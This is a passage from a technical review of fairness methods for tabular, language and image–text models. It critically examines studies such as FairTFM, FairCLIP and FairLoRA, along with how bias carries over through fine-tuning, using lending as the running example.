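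On the law school admissions and Adult datasets, switching the sensitive attribute changed FairPFN's average prediction by less than 0.01, and its accuracy was similar to an uncorrected model's. These measurements depend on causal diagrams that Robertson and colleagues had to assume for the real data. When the attribute isn't an independent starting cause, as it always is in their synthetic data, FairPFN behaves like an ordinary classifier. It also corrects for only one binary attribute, and on the law school data, correcting for race increased the correlation between predictions and sex.

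### FairTFM

*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* introduces FairTFM, which aims at equal rates between groups instead of causal fairness. Few tables come with labelled sensitive attributes, so the training procedure creates them from ordinary features. It removes a random feature from each synthetic table and treats it as the sensitive attribute. If the feature is continuous, the procedure divides its range into groups of random sizes. The same feature may be sensitive in one task and ordinary in the next, so the model has to learn from the examples which information to suppress.

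Each labelled example contains features, a label and a sensitive attribute. New rows contain only features, with a learned placeholder for the attribute, so the bank needn't know a new applicant's group. A transformer converts each new row into an internal representation, from which one output head predicts the label and another predicts the sensitive attribute. The loss adds the cross-entropy losses of the two heads:

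L = L(label) + λL(attribute)

By itself, this would reward the transformer for encoding the attribute well. A gradient reversal layer prevents that. It leaves the numbers unchanged on the way forward but multiplies the gradient by −1 on the way back from the attribute head. The attribute head still learns to predict the attribute, while the transformer's weights θ move in the direction that makes this harder:

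θ ← θ − η∇(L(label) − λL(attribute))

where η is the step size. A larger λ puts more weight on hiding the attribute. It has to be set before pretraining, so each value requires its own model.

The model is small, with six layers, and was pretrained on 300,000 tables of only 150 rows and six features each. After the model was trained with λ = 25, a separate classifier could barely predict the sensitive attribute from its internal representation. The classifier ranked a random pair of people from different groups correctly 54% of the time, compared with 75% using the representation from nanoTabPFN, the same kind of model without the fairness parts.

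The developers tested FairTFM on 120 tasks from the American census survey, one for each combination of five prediction problems, eight states and three sensitive attributes (gender, race and age). They also tested it on 12 tasks from six other datasets. They compared FairTFM with XGBoost, a widely used ensemble of decision trees, and with other methods.

| Model | Accuracy, 120 census tasks | Selection-rate gap | True-positive-rate gap | Accuracy, 12 other tasks | Selection-rate gap |
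|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-2.5 | 0.770 | 0.121 | 0.098 | 0.793 | 0.097 |
| XGBoost | 0.744 | 0.116 | 0.097 | 0.780 | 0.100 |
| FairPFN | 0.690 | 0.043 | 0.069 | 0.737 | 0.045 |
| FairTFM, λ = 0.7 | 0.729 | 0.077 | 0.065 | 0.752 | 0.049 |
| FairTFM, λ = 10 | 0.711 | 0.063 | 0.051 | 0.734 | 0.021 |
| FairTFM, λ = 25 | 0.688 | 0.059 | 0.025 | 0.708 | 0.011 |

The paper's main claim is that FairTFM reduces disparity by 32–75% relative to the strongest tabular foundation model, TabPFN-2.5, while lowering accuracy by 2–11%. The accuracy range mixes two comparisons. FairTFM's accuracy is 5.3–10.6% lower than TabPFN-2.5's in relative terms, or four to eight percentage points. The 2% figure is the loss relative to XGBoost.

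The best evidence for FairTFM is its comparison with nanoTabPFN, which had the same pretraining data, training budget and basic design. On ten tasks, FairTFM with λ = 0.7 was nearly as accurate and had consistently smaller gaps between groups. Fairness pretraining therefore works when everything else is equal. But a bank would more likely be choosing between FairTFM and TabPFN-2.5, and the evidence for FairTFM is weaker in that comparison.

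On the census tasks, randomly replacing some of TabPFN-2.5's predictions with a constant answer would match the λ = 25 model's accuracy and selection-rate gap if the constant answer were right 61% of the time on average, and the λ = 0.7 model's if it were right 66% of the time (own calculations). The paper doesn't report how common each label is. The commuting task splits people roughly at the median, so a constant answer would be right about half the time there and would have to average about 64% and 70%, respectively, on the other four tasks. Those rates are plausible, so FairTFM's advantage over random substitution remains unproven for the selection-rate gap. The paper also reports that accuracy and disparity lie on a nearly straight line across its models, as they would under random substitution.

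The 12 other tasks raise more doubt. Six come from Adult, COMPAS and the German credit data, where giving everyone the same prediction is right 70% of the time on average. If doing so is right 72% of the time on average in the other six, it would be as accurate overall as FairTFM with λ = 25 and have no gap (own calculations). The reported gap of 0.011 also has a reported standard deviation of 0.10. If no gap is negative, 36 results with that average, from 12 tasks and three runs, can have a standard deviation of at most about 0.07 (own calculation). The reported standard deviation may be a misprint, or gaps in opposite directions may have cancelled in the average.

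FairPFN has a smaller selection-rate gap on the census tasks than any final version of FairTFM, although it wasn't designed to reduce that gap. FairTFM with λ = 25 is about as accurate as FairPFN and has a much smaller true-positive-rate gap. The developers' claim that FairTFM beats FairPFN on accuracy and every disparity measure relies on versions saved during training, and choosing the right one would require labelled validation data. On the 12 other tasks, the final λ = 10 version has a selection-rate gap less than half the size of FairPFN's and nearly the same accuracy. The two models also differ in size and pretraining data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fairness definition.

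Results also varied by sensitive attribute. On income prediction in Alabama, the developers compared FairTFM with simpler models trained by exponentiated gradient, which retrains a model on reweighted data until it meets a chosen limit on disparity. For gender, FairTFM matched or beat these models on the true-positive-rate and equalized-odds gaps. For race, every method had larger gaps, and FairTFM was most competitive where the gaps were smallest. For age, the retrained models had better trade-offs on the true-positive-rate and equalized-odds gaps, and FairTFM was comparable only on the selection-rate gap.

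On the 12 other tasks, exponentiated gradient reduced XGBoost's selection-rate gap from 0.100 to 0.062 and lowered its accuracy only from 0.780 to 0.777. The developers chose its best setting using the test results, which makes it look better than it should. Still, replacing enough of its predictions at random with one constant answer would bring the gap down to FairTFM's 0.049 and keep accuracy above FairTFM's 0.752, as long as the constant answer were right at least 66% of the time (own calculation). FairTFM ranks people much better than the retrained XGBoost, which matters if the bank wants scores and not just decisions. It also handles a new task in a single pass, while exponentiated gradient needs new training for every task.

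### Prompts for language models

Language models can classify table rows written as text, and a bank can try to reduce disparity by changing that text. *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning* (Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compares four methods on four datasets, with gender as the sensitive attribute. The study measures parity as the lower selection rate divided by the higher.

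The simplest method adds an instruction about fairness to the prompt. No handwritten instruction worked for every model, so the language model wrote its own over 100 rounds. In each round, it received earlier instructions with the selection rates they had produced, and proposed a new one.

Soft prompts use 50 trainable vectors at the start of the input in place of a prompt's words. Training adjusts these vectors to reduce both the prediction error and the difference between the groups' probabilities of a positive answer. The model's weights stay fixed, though this method is closer to training than the others. The labels come from the model's earlier predictions, so the method needs no labelled data.

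The third method supplies examples of people who resemble the person being classified and have the same gender. It varies the proportion of positive examples separately for women and men. Raising the proportion for women raised their selection rate, whereas randomly chosen examples had no clear effect. The method works much like setting a separate threshold for each group, and it treats two otherwise identical applicants differently because of their gender.

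The table gives accuracy and the parity ratio on Adult.

| Model | Default prompt | Optimized instruction | Selected examples | Soft prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.77 / 0.78 | 0.77 / 0.94 | 0.76 / 0.94 | 0.73 / 0.94 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.83 / 0.36 | 0.81 / 0.55 | 0.80 / 0.93 | 0.75 / 0.90 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.79 / 0.51 | 0.78 / 0.95 | 0.76 / 0.91 | not reported |

The last method, self-correction, prompts a larger model to classify 40 people at once, compare the selection rates of women and men, and change some borderline answers if the rates differ by more than 15 percentage points. On Adult, it raised Llama 3 70B's ratio from 0.53 to 0.89 but lowered its accuracy from 0.78 to 0.71. Claude Sonnet's ratio rose from 0.50 to 0.98, and its accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.73. If the test data had Adult's usual mix of labels, always answering "no" would have given an accuracy of 0.75.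 On the health insurance task, self-correction made parity worse for both models.

Better parity sometimes came with less equal error rates. On a newer census income dataset, adding selected examples to the prompt raised Mistral's parity ratio from 0.86 to 0.99 without changing its accuracy, but lowered its equalized-odds ratio from 0.89 to 0.59. A bank with similar results would approve loans at nearly the same rate in both groups, but its error rates would differ widely between them.

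The choice of prompts also makes the results look better than they are. Cherepanova and colleagues picked prompts partly by their parity on the test data itself, and measured accuracy for this choice on only 50 labelled examples, which gives a standard error of about six points (own calculation). In practice, a prompt can be tuned for parity on the people awaiting a decision, because selection rates don't require labels, but parity on one batch doesn't show that the prompt will work on the next. Small changes in wording had large effects. Asking Mixtral to ensure an equal selection rate for both sexes gave a ratio of 0.99, while asking for an equal probability of the positive label gave 0.55.

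Because of this unpredictability, *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (Xian, Wan and Zhao, 2025) prompts the language model for probabilities and uses a conventional algorithm to enforce fairness, rather than prompting the model to be fair. For equalized odds, one prompt asks whether a person earns more than $50,000. Others ask for the person's likely race, first assuming that their income is above that level and then that it isn't. Together, the answers give the probability of every combination of race and income. A small model then adjusts these probabilities to fit labelled data, and a fair classifier uses them to make the decision.

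The approach follows from the same theory as Menon and Williamson's rule, which needs only probabilities of this kind. It works with commercial models that provide output probabilities but not weights. On five datasets, Xian and colleagues found good trade-offs between accuracy and disparity. With little training data, their method did better than fair classifiers trained on the raw table or on the language model's internal representations. Unlike a prompt instruction, it has a setting for how much disparity to allow. But it needs examples labelled with both the outcome and the sensitive attribute, and it can only be as good as the language model's probabilities.

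### Class names and directions in image–text models

When an image–text model works from class names alone, any disparity must come from its pretraining, those names or the decision threshold. The model converts a picture into a list of numbers x, called an embedding, and converts each class name into an embedding t of the same length. To choose between "nurse" and "doctor", it computes

score = x · (t(nurse) − t(doctor))

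and answers "nurse" if the score is positive. If captions in the pretraining data mostly used "nurse" for pictures of women, the embedding of "nurse" may lie closer to pictures of women in general. Male nurses would then get lower scores than female nurses in similar pictures. Rewording the class names moves t and can change the gap in either direction.

A correction without training starts by subtracting the embedding of "a photo of a woman" from that of "a photo of a man". Scaled to length 1, the result is a direction u that roughly represents gender. Writing d for the difference between the two class embeddings, the developer removes the part of d that lies along u:

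d′ = d − (d · u)u

The score then no longer depends on where a picture lies along that direction. This resembles correlation removal in tabular data, but here the classifier is a fixed linear rule, so it can't learn to use the traces that the correction leaves.

The gap can remain after the correction because gender also affects other parts of the embedding. Suppose female nurses score 0.10 higher than male nurses on average, and 0.06 of this comes from the direction u. The correction leaves a difference of 0.04, which might come from clothing or background (own example). If most nurses in the test pictures are women, the gender direction helped the model classify many of them correctly, so removing it may lower overall accuracy while helping male nurses. Worst-group accuracy would show such a gain. The correction also shifts all the scores, so a threshold of zero may no longer be appropriate,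 and a fair comparison has to vary the threshold here too.

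## What ordinary fine-tuning does to disparity

A bank that fine-tunes a model on its own borrowers usually trains it for accuracy alone, so the gaps between groups can widen or narrow. Which happens depends on the bank's data, what the model learned in pretraining, and how closely the model fits its training data.

### Where the change comes from

The loss is an average over all training rows, so a large group influences it more than a small one. Suppose a table has 90 older borrowers and 10 younger ones, and an update to the model corrects two predictions for older borrowers but introduces an error for a younger one. Accuracy rises by 1 percentage point overall and by 2.2 points for older borrowers, but falls by 10 points for younger borrowers (own calculation).

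Disparity also depends on how label rates differ between groups. If older people in the table repaid more often, a model that can infer age from the other columns lowers its loss by giving younger applicants lower scores wherever those columns leave repayment uncertain. The selection-rate gap can then grow even as the scores become more accurate.

Pretraining matters because fine-tuning changes only what the new data gives it a reason to change. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, illustrate this with a linear classifier, where the gradient from one training row is

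(σ(w · x) − y)x

x holds the row's features, w the weights and y the true label, and σ turns the score into a probability. If a feature is zero in every row, fine-tuning never changes its weight. Suppose the model learned in pretraining to give students lower scores, and the bank's table contains no students. Its weight for being a student then stays the same, so it still scores student applicants lower (own example). A deep network mixes its features, so old associations are preserved less cleanly, but they can survive for the same reason.

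The formula also shows how a close fit can hide a gap between groups. Once the predicted probability for a training row is close to the true label, the bracket is near zero and the row has almost no further effect. A gap can still remain on new cases, as with the face classifiers that Zietlow and colleagues studied. The bank can detect such a gap only on rows it kept out of training.

### Bias inherited from pretraining

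Salman and colleagues tested how much of a model's old behaviour survives adaptation. They trained a network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, after adding a yellow square to some of the dog pictures. They then adapted the network to other image tasks whose training pictures contained no squares. Adding a square to a test picture still caused errors, though fewer when they had fine-tuned the whole network than when they had retrained only the last layer. Adding squares at random to the new training pictures removed the effect under full fine-tuning, but did not fully remove it when they retrained only the last layer.

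Their test on faces is closer to the bank's problem. They trained a network to tell old people from young ones on celebrity photographs in which men were mostly old and women mostly young. They then adapted it using pictures of women only, half of them old and half young, but it tended to classify men as old even after full fine-tuning. When they retrained only the last layer, the tendency persisted even if the new pictures showed equal numbers of men and women of both ages.

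Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, were more optimistic. They pretrained one network to recognize gender, so that it would bring strongly gendered features to later tasks, and three comparison networks to recognize hats, fringes and chubby faces. They fine-tuned all layers of each network on 1,024 celebrity photographs for 11 attributes and measured the gap between women's and men's false-positive rates. For seven attributes, the gendered network's gap was no larger than the largest gap among the comparison networks. It was larger for the other four (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes).

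Inherited bias was more likely when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the new data or was harder to recognize than gender. The bias also decreased with more data. The gendered and comparison networks had similar gaps after about 512 pictures for earrings and about 4,096 for eyebags. A network without pretraining had smaller gaps but was much less accurate when data was scarce.

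Changing the mix of the fine-tuning data also helped. In one test, women made up 20% of the people with eyebags, and a pretrained network gave men a much higher false-positive rate than women. Wang and Russakovsky raised women's share in the fine-tuning data by collecting different pictures or reweighting the existing ones, and did not change the test data. The table gives the results, with accuracy measured as AUC, the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one.

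| Women's share of training pictures with eyebags | AUC, different pictures | False-positive-rate gap | AUC, reweighting | False-positive-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.892 | 0.45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.886 | 0.34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.17 |

The first step barely reduced accuracy. But Wang and Russakovsky didn't compare it with setting separate thresholds for men and women, which would also narrow this gap and needs no new pictures.

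They attribute the difference between their conclusion and that of Salman and colleagues to frozen layers. The yellow-square results support this explanation, since full fine-tuning on the scattered squares removed the bias. The women-only test shows that the new data must also contain examples that contradict the old association, such as pictures of young men.

*Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) reports a different result for RoBERTa, a pretrained language model fine-tuned to predict people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed. The fine-tuned model recognized male surgeons 1.3 times as often as female ones, and reducing the model's gender associations before fine-tuning hardly changed this. Even a version with no pretraining had nearly the same pattern of gaps across occupations (a correlation of 0.93),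 although its accuracy was 80.4% instead of 86.3%.

The fine-tuning data explained much more. In a regression, a 10% rise in the share of women in an occupation went with a 6.5% rise in the ratio of women's true-positive rate to men's. Reducing the pretrained association as much as the correction had for nurses went with only a 0.5% change in that ratio. Yet balancing the number of men and women in each occupation barely changed the pretrained model's gaps. Steed and colleagues suggest that balancing changes how often women appear but not how their biographies describe them. A regression on simple counts can therefore trace a gap to the data without showing how to fix it.

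The two studies agree more than they seem to. Wang and Russakovsky found that pretraining stopped mattering for eyebags once they had enough fine-tuning examples, and Steed and colleagues had about a hundred times that many. The studies do disagree on rebalancing, which worked on photographs but not on biographies.

Newer work has reopened the question of whether to correct a model before fine-tuning. In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) adjusted three language models so that "women" and "men" became about equally likely answers to questions such as who often struggles to repay a loan. Their training loss lowers the probability of the stereotyped answer, raises the probability of the other answer, penalizes the squared difference between the two probabilities, and limits changes on neutral text. They applied the models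 to Adult, the German credit data and a census employment task, choosing versions by accuracy alone. The gaps between groups were smaller in most settings, without a significant loss of predictive performance.

This partly contradicts Steed and colleagues. The difference may arise because the stereotypes Arzaghi and colleagues targeted are close to the tasks they tested. They also used some models only to extract features for another classifier, which leaves more of the pretraining in place than fine-tuning does.

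Whether bias carries over seems to depend on how people adapt the model. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) finds no significant transfer of bias through fine-tuning in earlier research, but its own experiments show that bias can carry over when users adapt a model by prompting. For image–text models, *From Global to Local* (2025) compared gaps between men and women, and between lighter- and darker-skinned people, before and after adaptation. A pretrained model that did better on one group didn't consistently do better on that group in the new task. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) is too general in stating that biases tend to carry over in fine-tuning, because a bank can't infer the gap in its fine-tuned model from the gap in the pretrained one.

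### TabPFN before and after fine-tuning

For tabular models, the closest comparison comes from Liu and colleagues, who tested TabPFN both with its weights unchanged and after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned it for ten epochs with up to 5,000 rows per batch, and its accuracy didn't collapse as TabICL's did in the TabTune study.

On Heart, a dataset of 303 medical records, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 0.96 to 0.99. For one sensitive attribute, apparently age, the selection-rate gap grew from 0.30 to 0.35 while the equalized-odds gap shrank from 0.05 to 0.03. Both changes are to be expected when a model becomes more accurate and base rates differ between groups. If the groups are of equal size, an accuracy of 0.99 puts the selection-rate gap within 0.02 of the difference in base rates, so that difference is between 0.33 and 0.37 (own calculation). The original model's gap was smaller because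 its errors happened to offset part of that difference. Fine-tuning would therefore appear to make the model less fair if one tracked only selection rates, but fairer if one tracked only error rates.

The figures are fragile. If a fifth of the records formed the test set, three points of accuracy amount to about two people (own calculation). Liu and colleagues also describe drawing samples of 500 rows from each dataset, which is impossible with 303 distinct records, so the data may contain repeated rows. If the same record was in both the training and test sets, the near-perfect accuracy partly reflects memorization.

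On the other small dataset, which concerns bank customers, accuracy stayed at 0.99. The equalized-odds gap fell from 0.14 to 0.08 for one sensitive attribute and rose from 0.09 to 0.10 for the other.

The biased-sampling tests, in which Liu and colleagues removed 70% of one subgroup, show whether fine-tuning makes a model more sensitive to who is missing from the data. Each cell gives the result for an unbiased sample of 500 rows, then for a biased one. The gaps are averages over two sensitive attributes.

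| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Selection-rate gap | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | Original | 0.98 → 0.97 | 0.40 → 0.41 | 0.04 → 0.08 |
| Heart | Fine-tuned | 0.97 → 0.96 | 0.41 → 0.42 | 0.06 → 0.11 |
| Bank | Original | 0.99 → 0.99 | 0.12 → 0.10 | 0.49 → 0.18 |
| Bank | Fine-tuned | 0.99 → 0.99 | 0.12 → 0.09 | 0.45 → 0.15 |
| Law school | Both | 0.90 → 0.89 | 0.19 → 0.15 | 0.49 → 0.33 |
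| Adult | Both | 0.86 → 0.81 | 0.16 → 0.23 | 0.29 → 0.34 |

Fine-tuning neither protected the model from biased sampling nor made it noticeably more vulnerable. On Heart, the fine-tuned model was now slightly worse than the original on every measure, which is another reason to doubt the earlier gain. The large gaps on the bank data depend on very few people, because a 99% accurate model can have an equalized-odds gap of 0.45 only if its mistakes fall on a subgroup that makes up at most about 2% of the test data (own calculation).

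On the law school and Adult data, the two models' results were identical to two decimals. All 500 rows fit into one batch, so ten epochs amount to about ten updates (own calculation), at a very low learning rate. The weights may hardly have moved, so the test is weak evidence about longer fine-tuning.

Liu and colleagues also added a misleading column to the data, which predicted the label in training but had the reverse relationship with it at test time. Ten epochs of fine-tuning didn't change how much TabPFN relied on this column, since accuracy changed by at most one point on any dataset. With or without fine-tuning, accuracy was 0.97 on the bank data and 0.21 on the law school data.

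### LoRA compared with full fine-tuning

LoRA trains far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning, so it might fit small or unusual groups less well. Ding, Liu and colleagues had reason to expect this in *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models* (2024), because earlier research had found that pruning a network, which also reduces its capacity to fit data, can widen accuracy gaps between groups.

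The comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning covered two image models, ViT-Base and the stronger Swin-v2-Large, and two language models, Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B. The image models classified faces by gender and by nine age bands, with race as the sensitive attribute. The language models detected hate speech in four sets of 6,081 to 13,976 short texts, grouped by whether the text targeted people's gender, race, religion or sexuality. Each experiment used five random seeds and a fifth of the data for testing. LoRA matched full fine-tuning in overall performance, so differences between groups couldn't simply reflect a weaker model.

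Ding and colleagues found no consistent pattern of LoRA widening the gaps. With ViT-Base, LoRA was less accurate at predicting the ages of Black people and had a larger equalized-odds gap on gender classification, but neither disadvantage appeared with Swin-v2-Large. On hate speech against religious groups, the method that looked fairer could differ between Llama-2 and Mistral. The fairness comparison between two models sometimes also depended on whether it used the selection-rate gap or the equalized-odds gap.

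The rank of the added matrices also made little difference when Ding and colleagues varied it from 0 to 768 for ViT-Base and up to 4,096 for the language models. If limited capacity caused disparity, the lowest ranks should have had the largest gaps. Group size also predicted a group's accuracy poorly, which fits what Kenfack and colleagues found when they balanced the groups for TabPFN. LoRA's predicted probabilities did cluster more around 0 and 1, a sign of overconfidence, so a bank that switches methods should recheck its thresholds.

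When Ding and colleagues fine-tuned the language models to translate from Turkish, whose pronouns don't mark gender, into English, the training data mattered more than the method. Both methods produced balanced pronouns when the training examples were balanced and stereotyped translations when the examples were stereotyped, though Llama-2 produced fewer of these with LoRA.

When Ding and colleagues tried to measure bias by asking models questions, the models sometimes gave almost the same answer every time. They fine-tuned the chat version of Llama-2 on restaurant and shop reviews, then asked whether each review's author could be male and, separately, whether the author could be female. On both questions, the model answered "yes" for 99.97% of reviews after full fine-tuning and for 0.15% after LoRA with rank 256, so neither version showed a gender gap.

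Ding and Chen report the same conclusion for the two image models in *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Vision Models*. The paper is a version of the same research, so it isn't independent confirmation, but it describes the training more fully. They tried learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.0003 for both methods, with up to 8 epochs for full fine-tuning and up to 12 for LoRA, and kept the best settings for each. If a bank runs both methods with the same default settings, any difference it measures may reflect how well those settings suit each method rather than the methods themselves.

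Ding and colleagues caution that failing to find unfairness doesn't show that a model is fair. They didn't test combined groups, such as Asian atheists. Their results justify choosing LoRA for its lower cost, but the bank still has to measure the gaps between groups in its final model.

### CLIP and BLIP-2 on eye scans

The evidence on image–text models comes from *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"* (Bakker, Bernardy and colleagues, 2025), which attempts to reproduce a method that Luo and colleagues proposed in 2024 to make CLIP, OpenAI's image–text model, fairer. The study used 10,000 scans of the back of the eye, each with a summary of the patient's clinical notes, to detect glaucoma. It also tested BLIP-2, which connects a frozen image model to a frozen language model through a small trainable part.

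Ordinary fine-tuning here means training the model to match each scan with its own notes, without using the glaucoma labels. Bakker and colleagues then froze the image features and trained a linear classifier on them to predict glaucoma. The table shows gaps in percentage points, with standard deviations over three runs.

| Attribute | Model | Selection-rate gap, before | After | Equalized-odds gap, before | After |
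|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | CLIP | 5.6 ± 0.8 | 2.6 ± 1.2 | 9.2 ± 0.9 | 10.2 ± 3.8 |
| Race | BLIP-2 | 9.6 ± 0.6 | 4.0 ± 1.5 | 11.1 ± 1.1 | 11.6 ± 1.3 |
| Gender | CLIP | 0.4 ± 0.0 | 1.6 ± 1.6 | 4.2 ± 0.3 | 6.5 ± 1.3 |
| Gender | BLIP-2 | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 2.4 ± 0.5 | 4.3 ± 0.9 | 8.3 ± 0.5 |
| Ethnicity | CLIP | 18.4 ± 1.7 | 13.6 ± 2.0 | 20.4 ± 1.9 | 17.9 ± 1.1 |
| Ethnicity | BLIP-2 | 7.8 ± 2.1 | 14.4 ± 2.9 | 13.7 ± 3.4 | 19.0 ± 5.1 |
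| Language | CLIP | 21.4 ± 3.9 | 9.7 ± 3.6 | 28.5 ± 8.8 | 22.6 ± 7.0 |
| Language | BLIP-2 | 23.6 ± 0.1 | 12.8 ± 1.7 | 18.8 ± 1.0 | 20.3 ± 2.3 |

Fine-tuning raised CLIP's AUC from 76.5% to 79.0% and BLIP-2's from 73.2% to 78.8%. Its effect on group gaps varied by attribute and model. For race, the selection-rate gap fell by more than half in both models, while the equalized-odds gap stayed about the same. For gender, the gaps grew, most clearly in BLIP-2. For ethnicity, the gaps shrank in CLIP and grew in BLIP-2.

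The selection-rate gap is most misleading for language. It roughly halved in both models, yet AUC for patients who spoke neither English nor Spanish fell by about eight points in each, from 75.4% to 67.2% in CLIP. English speakers gained three points in CLIP and more in BLIP-2. The group that lost accuracy is tiny, since English speakers make up 97.3% of the dataset, which leaves about 54 speakers of all other languages, including Spanish, among the 2,000 test patients (own calculation).

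The variation between runs is a reason for caution about all these results. After fine-tuning, CLIP's AUC had a standard deviation of 2.9 points across runs, up from 0.04 before and larger than the average gain of 2.5. A hospital that fine-tuned the model once could get a noticeably better or worse result by chance. The standard deviations are rough because they come from only three runs, and they don't include the uncertainty from having few patients in some groups.

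FairCLIP adds a fairness term to this training:

loss = CLIP loss + λ Σₐ d(all patients, group a)

The distance d compares two distributions of scores, each score measuring how well a scan matches its own notes. Minimizing d should make these scores similar across groups. The next table compares FairCLIP with ordinary fine-tuning when the model predicts glaucoma from two class descriptions, without a trained linear classifier. The results use a smaller version of CLIP, and each row comes from a model trained to be fair for the attribute in that row.

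| Attribute | Selection-rate gap, ordinary | FairCLIP | Equalized-odds gap, ordinary | FairCLIP | AUC, ordinary | FairCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 8.8 | 11.8 | 12.1 | 14.9 | 70.1 | 66.3 |
| Gender | 3.0 | 5.7 | 6.2 | 9.4 | 70.1 | 65.7 |
| Ethnicity | 11.4 | 5.5 | 16.1 | 11.4 | 70.1 | 65.3 |
| Language | 7.4 | 5.3 | 17.4 | 9.3 | 70.1 | 64.2 |

AUC fell in every row. The gaps shrank only for ethnicity and language, where one group dominates. Many of the differences are smaller than the standard deviations. For Spanish speakers, AUC fell from 62.8% to 50.9%, barely better than guessing, even though both language gaps shrank. With a larger version of CLIP, the models trained for ethnicity and language had smaller gaps and no loss of AUC, but the runs varied too much to establish a benefit.

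The fairness term did reduce the distance it targets. For Black patients, the distance was about 12,200 after ordinary fine-tuning and 31 after FairCLIP training for race, yet both racial gaps were larger after FairCLIP training. The term compares how well scans match their own notes, but the diagnosis depends on whether a scan is closer to the description of glaucoma or of its absence, so two groups can have identical matching scores and very different error rates. This probably explains why reducing the distance did not narrow the gaps.

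Bakker and colleagues also found that the original code differed from the published method. It rescaled each group's scores before comparing them, computed the scores with a different formula, and used the test data to choose the best model. After they corrected all three faults, the method roughly matched ordinary fine-tuning's AUC for gender, with smaller average gaps, but its AUC for race fell to 59.5%. They had tuned its settings for gender, so the comparison favours gender over race.

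The last experiment tested a version of the method on FairFace, a collection of face photographs balanced by race and gender, where the task was to predict gender. Training for racial fairness changed the selection-rate gap between races from 22.7 to 22.4 points and the equalized-odds gap from 14.1 to 13.1, with standard deviations of up to 2.5 points. AUC was about 98% either way.

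## Fine-tuning with a fairness objective

FairCLIP's fairness term targets the gaps in diagnosis only indirectly. Developers can target such gaps more directly by changing the loss, the layers that training updates, the weight of each training row, or the inputs to a frozen model. These methods differ in when they require group membership, which a bank may know for past borrowers but not new applicants.

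### Adding a penalty to the loss

The most direct method adds the gap to the loss:

L = prediction loss + λ × gap

A larger λ puts more emphasis on closing the gap. The bank can't use the selection-rate gap itself, because gradient steps need a quantity that changes smoothly with the model's weights. Raising an applicant's score from 0.42 to 0.43 changes no decision at a threshold of 0.5, so the gap stays the same and its gradient is zero. The usual substitute is the difference between the groups' average scores. For the true-positive-rate gap, the averages include only people who repaid.

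The gap in average scores can be zero even when the gap in approval rates is large. Suppose two older applicants both score 0.6, while two younger ones score 0.9 and 0.3. Both groups average 0.6, but both older applicants get loans and only one younger applicant does (own example). *FairIF* (Wang, Wu and He, 2022) uses a closer approximation, Gumbel-softmax, which moves each score towards 0 or 1 while keeping the output smooth.

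Training computes the penalty on one batch at a time, and a batch contains few people. If one borrower in ten is young, nearly one in five batches of 16 rows has no young borrower, so there is no gap to compute. With 16 people from each group, a model that selects half of both groups overall will typically show a gap of about 0.18 by chance (own calculations). This noise also biases the training. If the penalty squares the difference between average scores, its expected value in a batch is

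(true gap)² + σ²/n(older) + σ²/n(younger)

where σ² is the variance of scores within each group and n the number of people from that group in the batch (own derivation). The model can reduce the last two terms by giving everyone similar scores, even if the true gap is already zero. Larger batches make these terms smaller.

A large λ also favours giving everyone the same answer. Suppose the prediction loss is the error rate. The bank's model has an error of 0.16 and a selection-rate gap of 0.28, while lending to everyone has an error of 0.50 and no gap. Once λ exceeds 1.2, lending to everyone has the lower total loss (own calculation). Lending to the most promising 40% of each group is one better compromise, but training is not guaranteed to find it.

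If the bank penalizes two gaps at once, there may be no good compromise to find. Chai, Lu and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking Pareto Frontier*, prove that when base rates differ, a classifier with no selection-rate gap and no equalized-odds gap can't be more accurate than the better of the two constant answers. Equalized odds gives both groups the same true-positive rate t and false-positive rate f. A group with base rate b then has a selection rate of

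f + b(t − f)

and this can be the same for two different values of b only if t = f. The model then selects people who repay and people who default equally often, so its predictions carry no information about repayment.

Sukumaran, Romero-Sorian and colleagues (2024), in *FairLoRA*, add a penalty to LoRA that compares average losses instead of rates:

L = prediction loss + λ Σ (L(g) − L̄)²

Here L(g) is the average loss of group g in the batch, L̄ is the mean of these averages, and the sum runs over all groups. Constant scores can also minimize this penalty. If everyone gets a score of 0.5, the cross-entropy loss is 0.69 for every person in every group (own calculation). Sukumaran and colleagues acknowledge that equal but very poor performance would minimize it. They argue that the prediction loss prevents this, and they never observed it, but they generally chose models by accuracy, which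 would have screened out such models.

They tested the penalty on three pretrained image models (CLIP, DiNO and ViT), with values of λ from 0.01 to 100. The formula works for any groups, but they used it mainly to even out the loss across classes, such as the 40 kinds of object in GeoDE, a collection of photographs from six world regions. With 40 classes, a batch of 64 photographs averages fewer than two per class (own calculation), so the noise can be severe.

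The experiment closest to a test of group disparity uses Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds shown against land or water backgrounds. With LoRA, the fairness penalty reduced CLIP's true-positive-rate gap between backgrounds from 43.9 to 37.8 points. For the other two models with LoRA, and for all three with full fine-tuning, the gap changed by no more than about 1.5 points, which is within the variation between runs. On this dataset, the claim that FairLoRA reliably improves fairness across models therefore holds only for CLIP. Using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning reduced the gap more than the penalty did. Without the penalty, the gaps were 28 to 44 points with LoRA and 38 to 53 points with full fine-tuning, and LoRA was also more accurate for every model.

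### LoRA when the bank can't see the groups

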